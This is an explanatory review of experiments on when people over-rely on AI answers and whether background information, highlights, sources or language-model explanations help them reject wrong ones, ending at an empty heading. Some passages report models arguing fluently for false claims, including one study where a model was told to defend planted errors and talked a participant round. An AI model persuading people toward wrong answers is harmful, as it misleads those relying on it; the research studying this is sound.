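# Hal Daumé III and Navita Goyal on human reliance on AI and explanations

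## What trust and reliance mean, and how they are measured

Navita Goyal and Hal Daumé III are computer scientists who have run experiments at the University of Maryland on when people accept an AI system's output and whether extra information helps them reject its mistakes. Goyal began her doctorate at Maryland in 2021 with Daumé as her adviser. They still publish together, and their *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) is about ways of controlling language models. Daumé is a professor of computer science and, according to the staff profile *Hal Daumé III* from UMIACS, the university's institute for advanced computer studies, directs the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS).

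The core of this work is three experiments. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) put background information beside the answers of a question-answering system. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) showed people explanations of loan predictions from a biased model. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) had people check factual claims using explanations written by a language model. The findings from all three concern people using AI systems from 2023 or earlier.

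### Attitude and act

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is what a person does with an output, which in these experiments means accepting or rejecting it. A person's reliance may not match their trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure both, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, while someone else may have to rely on a system they trust little.

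Trust also changes with experience. Dispositional trust is a person's attitude towards AI in general before they use a particular system, and learned trust is their attitude towards that system after using it. A survey at the end of an experiment measures some of both. Goyal and colleagues asked participants how much confidence they had in the model after ten questions, and a high rating could come from the ten answers or from an opinion the participant already held.

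In the TRAILS interview *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, Daumé described trust as roughly a willingness to turn something over to someone else when there is real risk to oneself. He trusts Google Maps, for instance, not to drive him into a river. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) also make risk a condition of trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, and they conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. An online worker who earns a couple of dollars for judging trivia answers loses very little by accepting a wrong one. Reliance is easier to observe under such conditions because accepting an answer counts as reliance whatever the stakes, though low stakes may well make people less careful.

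### Counting acceptances

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Trust is miscalibrated when it does not match how often the system is right, and people's confidence in their own judgments can be miscalibrated too. To detect this, Goyal and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 after every question and averaged the ratings separately for accurate and inaccurate judgments.

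An invented example shows how these measures behave. A system answers ten questions and gets seven right. Three people go through the answers.

| User | What the user does | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | accepts all ten | 70% | 100% (3 of 3) | 0% (0 of 7) |
| Ben | rejects two wrong answers and one right one | 80% | 33% (1 of 3) | 14% (1 of 7) |
| Carla | rejects all three wrong answers and three right ones | 70% | 0% (0 of 3) | 43% (3 of 7) |

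Ann's 70% is the always-agree baseline, the accuracy a person would reach by accepting every AI output. Ben's accuracy is only ten points higher, although he caught two of the AI's three mistakes. Carla has the same accuracy as Ann but never accepted a wrong answer, so accuracy alone would not show that the two use the AI differently.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate, then

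accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

When *p* is 0.7, over-reliance affects only 30% of the accuracy score. A person who went from accepting every mistake to accepting none would gain 30 points, or fewer if they also rejected more right answers. If the system is right 95% of the time, the same change would add at most five points, and a user who accepts every answer without checking would score 95%. Goyal and colleagues showed each participant seven right answers and three wrong ones, the same split as in the example, so a small change in accuracy in their study can accompany a large change in over-reliance.

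### Accepting what one cannot check

Suppose one of the seven right answers gives the birthplace of a minor painter. Ann has never heard of him, and nothing else on the screen mentions where he was born, but she accepts the answer. Her acceptance counts as appropriate reliance because the answer was right, even though she would have accepted the wrong town just as readily.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the trustworthiness of the system causes it. To test for this, they propose measuring a person's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring the trust again. If it does not change, something else is causing it, perhaps a polished interface. On this view, trust can be unwarranted even when the model is good and never fails its users. Goyal and colleagues take a similar view of reliance. They find a high rate of acceptance "still concerning" when people lack the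 information to assess an answer, even if the answers are right.

That verdict may not hold in some cases. Jacovi and colleagues also allow trust to rest on a track record, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. If Ann had seen the system get hundreds of similar questions right, her trust would depend on how good the system was, and she would not have trusted a worse one. The past questions must resemble the present one. Daumé makes a broader point in his interview. He trusts the driver of an 18-wheeler in the next lane without knowing him, because there are licences, insurance, rules for building trucks and a phone number on the back to call if something goes wrong. He counts that sort of accountability as part of trust in AI, whereas Jacovi and colleagues class trust in a system's developers as trust between people and leave it out of their definition.

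A system's good record doesn't show which three answers are wrong. Someone who accepts every answer because of that record has warranted trust and an over-reliance rate of 100%. Accepting everything may even be sensible if checking takes a lot of effort and mistakes do little harm, so a high rate alone doesn't show that someone was careless. But to do better than the always-agree baseline, a person needs some way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Daumé suggests in the interview that a system should communicate when it is unsure, so that the person can make a better-informed decision. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the general point with a model that is right only half the time. If an explanation reveals the kinds of case on which the model tends to be right, a user can have good reason to trust it on those cases, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

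### Whether explanations help

Many researchers hoped that explanations would generally help users judge when to rely on an AI's output. In this literature, an explanation is information shown with an output to account for it, such as highlighted words or a written justification. These researchers expected users to examine an answer more closely if its explanation made no sense.

Early studies seemed to support this, since people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores, whether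 or not it helped them think.

Their own experiments therefore used an AI about as accurate as unaided people. It was 84% accurate at judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and 65% accurate on questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence score were 89% accurate, and those who also saw the words behind the AI's choice were 88% accurate.

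Although the average was flat, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply make people agree. The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% on the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest this may be because most people could spot those mistakes unaided and learned to discount the AI. Low-quality machine explanations cannot fully explain these results, because the researchers wrote the explanations for the law school questions themselves. They adapted a preparation book for the correct options and composed a supporting argument for each of the others.

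In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, so an explanation that takes as much work to check as doing the task gives them no reason to check it. To test this, they asked participants which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. A yes-or-no task would have measured overreliance poorly, because someone guessing at random would agree with half of the wrong suggestions. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and the route ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

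In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route did not change over-reliance on small or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a reduction on medium ones. It did reduce over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. Later studies in the series varied the explanation and the pay. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), turn-by-turn written directions did not reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty, routes that changed colour at the wall reduced it more than plain ones, and people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them a bonus.

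These results conflict less with those of Bansal and colleagues than they first appear to. Bansal's participants judged a beer or book review in about 17 seconds, so highlighting a few words in it saved them hardly any work. The maze task is a favourable test for explanations, because Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a line through a wall, which visibly proves the answer wrong. A fluent paragraph arguing for a wrong answer offers no such proof. The maze finding supports explanations that make errors easy to spot, but it leaves open how many explanations outside a maze can do that.

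### How researchers measure reliance now

Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies, published since 2018, that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Sixteen of these reported accuracy, thirteen over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. Ten measured reliance from people's final decisions, as in the table above. Another ten used a finer method, introduced in 2023, in which the person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then may change the answer. Researchers can then count how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often people who were initially right keep their answer despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance). The remaining two examined whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

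The first answer matters because a person can agree with a system without being influenced by it. Suppose Ann had answered alone first, and on two of the three questions that the system got wrong, she had made the same mistake by herself. On the third, she was right but switched to the system's answer. She also disagreed at first on three questions where the system was right, and switched to its answer each time. Her relative AI reliance is 100% and her relative self-reliance is zero. Raees and Papangelis complain in their review that the field has no agreed measures, but they define over-reliance in two ways themselves. The definition in their main text counts wrong answers accepted, so Ann's over-reliance is still 100%. The formula in their appendix counts only right answers abandoned for wrong advice and divides by all the initial disagreements, which gives one in four, or 25%.

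Over-reliance rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without looking up how each team computed them. The evidence is also limited because 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online workers, often on tasks far from their own work. Most measures also assume that an output is simply right or wrong, which suits a loan prediction better than a page of generated text.

Goyal and colleagues used the simple version of the measure, the share of the system's wrong answers that a participant agreed with. They showed the system's answer from the start, so the rate includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. Because they assigned participants to conditions at random, such people should be spread about evenly across the groups, which makes a difference between groups easier to interpret than the rate in any one group.

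## Does background information help people catch wrong answers?

Suppose someone asks a question-answering system which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The system finds the Wikipedia paragraph about the film, which lists the main cast, and answers "Alicia Vikander". Vikander is Swedish, so the answer is wrong. But the paragraph doesn't give anyone's nationality, so a user who doesn't already know that Vikander is Swedish can't spot the mistake.

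Goyal and colleagues use this example to argue that a model may be able to answer a question from information that isn't enough for a person to check the answer. A language model learns many facts in training and can also reach a right answer by a shortcut, so it may do well with an incomplete paragraph. Users who see only that paragraph lack the fact they need. The researchers tested whether it would help to add background information, which in this example is a second paragraph saying that Vikander is a Swedish actress from Gothenburg. The added paragraph lets users check the model's answer, though it doesn't explain how the model reached it.

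Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reached a similar view by reviewing earlier experiments. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation, and that its faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters much less. In the experiments they list, explanations helped people and AI together outperform either alone only when they made checking possible, as the drawn routes did in the maze study. Highlighted words in a film review don't make checking possible, because a reviewer can praise the special effects and still hate the film. But a person can check an answer about where Albert Einstein was born if the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia saying he was born in Ulm.

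Fok and Weld built their theory to fit existing results, so new experiments are a better test of it. Goyal and colleagues chose a task where extra information should help if the theory is right.

### How the experiment worked

The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Goyal and colleagues used only questions that needed exactly two paragraphs. Every participant saw the paragraph containing the right answer, and the other paragraph served as the background.

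The answers came from BERT, a language model with 336 million parameters, trained here to pick a short answer out of a paragraph. It was right on about 76% of HotpotQA questions, with or without the second paragraph. The researchers kept only questions on which its answer stayed the same either way, so that background could change a participant's judgment but not the answer being judged. They also kept only answers for which the model's confidence was between 0.55 and 0.65. They reasoned that a less confident system might decline to answer, and a more confident one might not need a person to check it. This left about 6,200 of some 85,000 questions.

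This was a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which researchers supply by hand something that a finished system would produce automatically. BERT answered the questions, but the background paragraphs came from HotpotQA's annotations, which record the paragraphs each question depends on. The experiment therefore tested something close to the best case for background information. If a search tool had chosen the paragraphs and they had not helped, the researchers could not have told whether background was useless or the tool had chosen badly.

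The researchers recruited 100 people online and kept the responses of 95. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no background, background, mixed background, or background with the key sentences highlighted. Participants read that the system was right 70% of the time, then agreed or disagreed with ten answers and rated their confidence in each judgment.

In the mixed condition, the second paragraph was relevant on some questions and irrelevant on others. One question in the pool asks which actor, first seen in the *Blackadder* episode "The Foretelling", also played Captain Darling. BERT answered Rowan Atkinson, but the right answer is Tim McInnerny. The relevant background is a short biography of McInnerny that mentions the part. The irrelevant background is a biography of Atkinson, which is related to the question but doesn't mention Captain Darling.

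### What background changed

| | No background | Background | Mixed, germane | Mixed, ungermane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong answers | 61% | 47% | 53% | 60% |
| Agreement with right answers | 88% | 88% | 93% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 78% | 65% |
| Confidence in accurate judgments (1–5) | 4.05 | 4.49 | 4.12 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in inaccurate judgments (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.16 |

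Background reduced over-reliance by 14 percentage points and left agreement with right answers unchanged. Accuracy rose by only four points, because just three answers in ten were wrong:

accuracy without background = 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.39 = 0.733

accuracy with background = 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.775.

A participant who accepted every answer would have been right 70% of the time. Over ten questions, the average participant accepted 1.8 of the three wrong answers without background and 1.4 with it, and rejected about 0.8 of the seven right ones either way. The accuracy gain was too small to be statistically convincing (*p* = 0.14). If background made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in seven.

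People with no background still accepted wrong answers less often than right ones, so they weren't just guessing. Some probably already knew the subject, for example from watching *Blackadder*. More surprisingly, people who had the missing fact in front of them accepted almost half of the wrong answers. The experiment doesn't establish why. Participants earned a flat $2.25 and took a median of nine minutes to finish the study, or less than a minute per question. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect people to do little checking when they have so little to gain from it.

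Fok and Weld's paper also gives a reason not to blame everyone who accepted a wrong answer. They distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate only if the answer turns out right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. A participant who knew nothing about the subject and saw no background had only one useful fact, that the system was right 70% of the time, so accepting every answer was the best available strategy. Being certain about those answers is harder to defend. One participant noticed that an article covered only one of the two games in the question, but chose "certain" anyway because "most of the time, AI made the right prediction".

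With ungermane paragraphs, accuracy was 65%, below both the always-agree baseline and the 73% reported for people with no background. An appendix to the paper gives the no-background figure as 78%, but ungermane background comes out worse on either figure. People accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no background, but they rejected many more right ones. They may have noticed that the second paragraph didn't support the answer and counted that against it. Goyal and colleagues take the difference between the two kinds of background as evidence that people were reading it, which seems fair, since people who ignored it would have behaved the same with both. The result also suggests that a product whose search tool often fetches the wrong paragraph could leave its users worse off than if it showed them no background.

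### How firm the result is

The 95 people were split across four conditions, so each condition had about 24 people and only about 72 judgments of wrong answers. A fall from 61% to 47% between two groups of that size would not be convincing. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.01, but a rough calculation gives about 0.09.

The explanation is probably in an earlier workshop paper on the same work by Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, *Background Explanations Reduce Users' Over-reliance on AI*. It describes four conditions, background or no background, each with or without highlights, and the same 61% and 47% are averages over people who saw highlights and people who did not. That would mean about 48 people in each group being compared, and the standard errors in the later paper are consistent with that number. The main result would then be better supported than the later paper's description of its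 conditions implies, though it is still borderline. Because making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, the researchers used a corrected significance threshold of 0.01, which the fall in over-reliance only just meets. They also report that their results held after accounting for differences between participants.

In the mixed condition, participants accepted 53% of wrong answers when the background was germane and 60% when it was not. The difference is in the same direction, but with only about 36 wrong answers of each kind, it could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52), so it adds little support.

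Goyal and colleagues write in their summary that background significantly increases confidence in both accurate and inaccurate judgments, but the *p*-values they report, 0.08 and 0.03 respectively, are both above their own significance threshold. The 0.08 looks like a misprint, because a rise from 4.05 to 4.49 with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.04 should give a far smaller value, and the workshop paper reports 0.0 for the same comparison. The rise in confidence in inaccurate judgments, which is the more worrying of the two, is not significant by their threshold.

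That rise is also hard to interpret, because background changes which judgments are inaccurate. If it mostly helps people correct mistakes they were unsure about, the remaining mistakes are the ones they felt sure of, and average confidence in mistakes goes up even if no one becomes more confident. The gap between confidence in accurate and inaccurate judgments also widened slightly, from 0.50 to 0.60 points, so participants' confidence was if anything a better guide to their accuracy with background than without it. The experiment does not establish overconfidence, though I would not rule it out.

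The researchers acknowledge that the dataset contains errors. One of their example questions asks about a song in a 1965 film starring Jon Voight, but the background paragraph describes the film, *Midnight Cowboy*, as a 1969 adaptation of a 1965 novel. A careful reader might reject the answer because of the wrong date and be marked wrong.

BERT's answers were also only a few words long, and a reader could check each one against a single extra paragraph. Goyal and colleagues do not expect their findings to apply directly to long, open-ended answers. A page of chatbot text can contain dozens of claims, and the reader may need different background information to check each one.

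### Why highlights did not help

In the fourth condition, the researchers highlighted the sentences that HotpotQA's annotations mark as essential to the answer, which should have helped if people were missing errors because two paragraphs took too much effort to read. The highlights made no visible difference to how often participants accepted wrong answers (46% with highlights and 47% without) or how confident they were in their mistakes. In the workshop paper, Goyal and colleagues suggest that the passages may have been too short for highlights to be useful. With a sample this size, the study could also have missed an effect of ten points in either direction.

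Highlights did help in another experiment from the same year. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) asked bilingual people to find differences in meaning between a sentence and its translation. Their method uses a model that scores how similar the two sentences are. It looks for a pair of corresponding phrases whose removal would raise the score, and highlights both. For example, it might highlight "national anthem" and the French *chant patriotique* ("patriotic song").

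In the first of two studies, with 12 people for each language pair, those who saw highlights found small differences more accurately in both French and Spanish. The researchers used a lenient significance level of 0.1. For the second study, they recruited 40 people to look for serious errors in English translations from Portuguese. Highlights helped people catch errors in which a word or two reversed the meaning of a sentence, such as "harms" in place of "benefits". They did not significantly help people catch more obvious errors, such as an invented phrase.

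Contrastive highlights leave the reader with less work than highlights that only mark relevant text. A highlighted sentence about Vikander's nationality is relevant, but the reader still has to connect it with the film and the wording of the question. A contrastive highlight puts the suspected error next to the phrase it should match, so a bilingual reader can compare them at once. This fits Fok and Weld's view that ease of checking is what matters. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the translation participants had no AI answer to accept or reject. Some of them also complained of false alarms or worried that they would overlook errors in unhighlighted text.

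Highlights can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. People took 47 seconds on average to check these answers, compared with 62 seconds without highlights. They were better at recognising right answers but also more likely to believe wrong ones. A model can use every fact in the question and still reason badly from them, so the highlights are weak evidence that the answer is right.

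### When people have to look for the background themselves

Goyal and colleagues showed participants the missing fact, but someone using a chatbot usually has to decide whether to look for it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, whose prepared answers were wrong half the time. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. 82 people consulted sources other than AI on every question, and 63 never did. The choice depended much more on the person than on the question, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. But the researchers measured that trust after the task, so the task may have affected it.

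Visiting more of these sources was not associated with higher accuracy. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which search results tend to mislead, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer. Someone who searched could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the mistake, which is worse than finding an irrelevant one.

For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the model's responses and measured over-reliance by how far those errors affected the finished work. In the trip-planning task, people who over-relied more pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs,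 and left it unedited. Those who over-relied less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before using the model, return to the model less often, and make finer edits.

The fifth pattern is the most relevant to background information. Nine people in the ranking task paused, questioned the model about its answer, and then relied on it heavily. One participant reported explaining their disagreement to the model, "and it convinced me". This was a hard test because Liu and colleagues had instructed the model to defend its errors. Still, it shows the risk of relying on a model for the facts needed to catch its own mistakes. The patterns are correlations, and the researchers note that the 15-minute limit could also have made people copy in a hurry.

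No one appears to have published a repeat of the background experiment with a current model. The closest study is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 people judged answers about three news articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three paragraphs chosen by a search method, and a third saw an AI-written explanation. The first two groups were about equally accurate, at 86% and 83%, but the second was faster. People who saw only the paragraphs accepted 65% of answers, fewer than the 70% that were right. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when they could not fully check it against the paragraphs, much as Goyal's participants seem to have done with irrelevant background. Because all three groups had some kind of support, the experiment cannot show how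 background compares with no support.

A direct repeat would also need enough wrong answers. The language model that Irons and colleagues used made no mistakes on their articles, so they had to ask it for plausible false answers. Yazan and colleagues had the same problem because current models could answer most of the questions that earlier ones got wrong. BERT made its own mistakes on about a quarter of HotpotQA questions. Mistakes that researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes by itself.

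## When a written explanation argues for the wrong answer

In the summer of 2023, researchers gave ChatGPT Wikipedia passages and the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third all-time among baseball managers, with 2,326 wins. When they asked it to explain why the claim was true, it wrote that, according to Wikipedia, Torre "ranks third all-time in MLB history". It gave his correct rank, fifth, when they asked it to explain why the claim was false.

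A written explanation gives the reader an argument for a verdict, whereas background information, such as the paragraph giving Alicia Vikander's nationality, does not. If the verdict is wrong, the reader still gets an argument for it, and a language model can write that argument as fluently as a sound one.

The Torre example comes from Si, Goyal and colleagues, who wanted to know whether people check claims better with a language model's explanations or with search results.

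### Checking claims with ChatGPT

The researchers recruited 80 people online, 16 in each of five conditions, and asked each person to judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset whose contributors wrote them from Wikipedia to fool other people. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search tool had picked, about 1,900 words if they opened them all. A third group instead saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, had written from the same paragraphs. Each explanation included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

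People were 59% accurate unaided, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. They were much faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 with passages.

But someone who copied every ChatGPT verdict would have scored about 78%, slightly better than the people with explanations did. The gap could be due to chance in a group of 16, but nothing suggests that their own judgment improved on ChatGPT's.

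The table splits accuracy by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict, including for groups that didn't see it.

| Shown with the claim | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Since every claim is either true or false, 35% accuracy means that people accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts. The unaided group got 51% of these claims wrong, so wrong explanations raised the error rate by about 14 points. Si and colleagues call this increase significant, but each person saw only four or five wrong explanations, and the reported *p*-values match one-sided tests. A rough two-sided calculation gives a *p*-value of about 0.1. The evidence is stronger for the 19-point gap between explanations and passages, where the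 *p*-value is about 0.03.

Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught a mistake most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

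Passages didn't solve the problem either, since 54% accuracy is barely better than guessing. One reason is that ChatGPT was wrong more often when the search tool had missed some of the evidence (32% of the time, compared with 20% otherwise), and readers needed that evidence too. People with passages were also more confident in their wrong judgments than people with explanations.

### Arguing both sides

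A contrastive explanation, as Si and colleagues use the term, is a pair of arguments, one for the claim and one against it, with no overall verdict. They hoped that comparing the two would make people think harder. On claims where the single explanation was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 56%, but where it was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Right explanations were more than three times as common, so the net effect was a loss of about six points:

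0.22 × 21 − 0.78 × 14 ≈ −6.

Readers who saw an argument for each side no longer had ChatGPT's verdict, which was usually right, and had to decide for themselves. Most often they chose the side whose argument seemed stronger, which is unreliable because a model can make up facts, such as Joe Torre's rank. Sometimes ChatGPT failed to argue the side it had been assigned, which helped readers because they took the conclusion both arguments shared as the answer. Readers given paired arguments did about as well as readers given passages on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, and somewhat worse on the rest. The paired arguments reduced over-reliance mainly by removing the verdict, and didn't make readers much better at finding the right answer.

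The last group saw both the passages and the single explanation. The paper's introduction says this significantly reduced over-reliance, but the results section gives *p* = 0.15 for the rise from 35% to 43%. Compared with passages alone, the combination was eight points better where the explanation was right and 11 points worse where it was wrong, and neither difference was significant. Weighting these differences by how often ChatGPT was right would put the combination about four points ahead. The researchers conclude that it offers no added benefit, which seems too strong for groups of 16. But the combination saved no time, at 2.7 minutes per claim.

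Whether paired arguments help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If they raise accuracy by *g* points on its wrong answers and lower it by *l* points on its right ones, they help only when the share of right answers is below

*g* / (*g* + *l*).

For the fact-checking study this is 21/35, or 60%.

A later experiment with stronger models gives a similar threshold. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 people answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Those who read an argument for the answer accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. Those who read arguments both for and against it accepted 68% and 47%. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 60% compared with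 58%, but at the same acceptance rates it would have been lower if the AI had been right more than about 64% of the time. These thresholds are rough, and people might behave differently with a more accurate system. Still, arguing both sides of every answer looks like a poor way to raise accuracy when a model is usually right. It could be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

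Palod and colleagues also conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces before answering, increase false trust, but their results don't support this. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47%, and was between 41% and 44% with any kind of explanation. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. With 25 people per condition and no significance tests, even the advantage of the paired arguments is only suggestive.

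### When there is nothing to look up

Some questions can't be settled by a single fact. In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025), including Daumé, asked 95 people which of two writers had written a short "mystery post". All the texts in a question came from the same document, so people had to judge by style rather than topic.

Each participant judged ten posts, first alone and then with an AI's prediction, which was wrong on five of them. Some saw only the prediction. Others also saw a rationale describing stylistic similarities, two rewrites of the post (one in each candidate's style), or both. The rewrite in the true author's style was supposed to change the post less. The model Qwen2.5-14B made the predictions and rationales, and Llama 3 8B wrote the rewrites.

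No type of explanation improved overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell in every group after people saw its prediction. Confidence rose in every group, whether the AI was right or wrong.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right: person switched from wrong to right | AI wrong: person was right and stayed right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Rationale | 14.2% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites | 12.5% | 54.2% |
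| Both | 15.7% | 32.2% |

Bao and colleagues call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but they divide by all the trials on which the AI was right or wrong, including those where the person already agreed with it. So the rates depend partly on how good people were at the task without the AI.

The researchers conclude that rewrites supported appropriate reliance, but this rests on a small difference between 54.2% (65 of 120 trials) and 56 of 120 for the prediction alone. The evidence that showing both explanations did harm is stronger. People in that group kept a right answer against the AI on only 37 of 115 trials, and their accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount when the AI was wrong. They also reported the largest drop in mental effort, which suggests that they took the two explanations together as a good reason to stop checking.

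Writing explanations also made the AI less accurate. When asked directly who wrote a post, Qwen2.5-14B was right 92% of the time in the researchers' tests. When it first wrote the stylistic analysis that served as the rationale, it was right 57% of the time, or 67% with rewrites. The researchers accepted the lower accuracy because the direct method produced no explanations to show.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and answered correctly 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations from a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, so people who saw explanations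 scored about 12 points higher than they would have by always agreeing with it. The explanations probably helped because each test question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. That would fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify.

### Adding sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran a larger test of explanations and sources. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o write an explanation for each right and each wrong answer and took the links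 from the AI search engine Perplexity.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The rates for wrong answers are high because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong unaided, so the differences between rows matter more than the rates themselves. In both this experiment and the fact-checking study, people accepted the most wrong answers with an explanation alone, fewer with an explanation and sources, and the fewest with sources alone.

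Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, including one that answered yes to the Brazil question and then gave population figures that come to about half. People again agreed less often when the explanation was inconsistent, with 70% of those answers compared with 83% of the answers that had consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not assign the inconsistencies at random, so those three questions may have been easier. If better models contradict themselves less, people will lose one of the few signs of error they seem to notice.

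Most participants never opened a link. Those who did were more accurate when the AI was wrong (37% compared with 24%), though people who click may be more careful anyway. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting two evidence passages behind buttons on the same screen. Their 208 participants judged fact-checks by Qwen2.5-14B and could use its verdict or choose to do more research. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the study, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and explanations did not increase over-reliance. This is the clearest exception to the general pattern, possibly because the evidence was easy to reach.

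Irons and colleagues found that people who saw explanations by the model GPT-OSS-20B judged answers quickly but caught fewer errors than people who saw the article or extracts from it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on predictions but did not make people's decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions were better at telling which were right.

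### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

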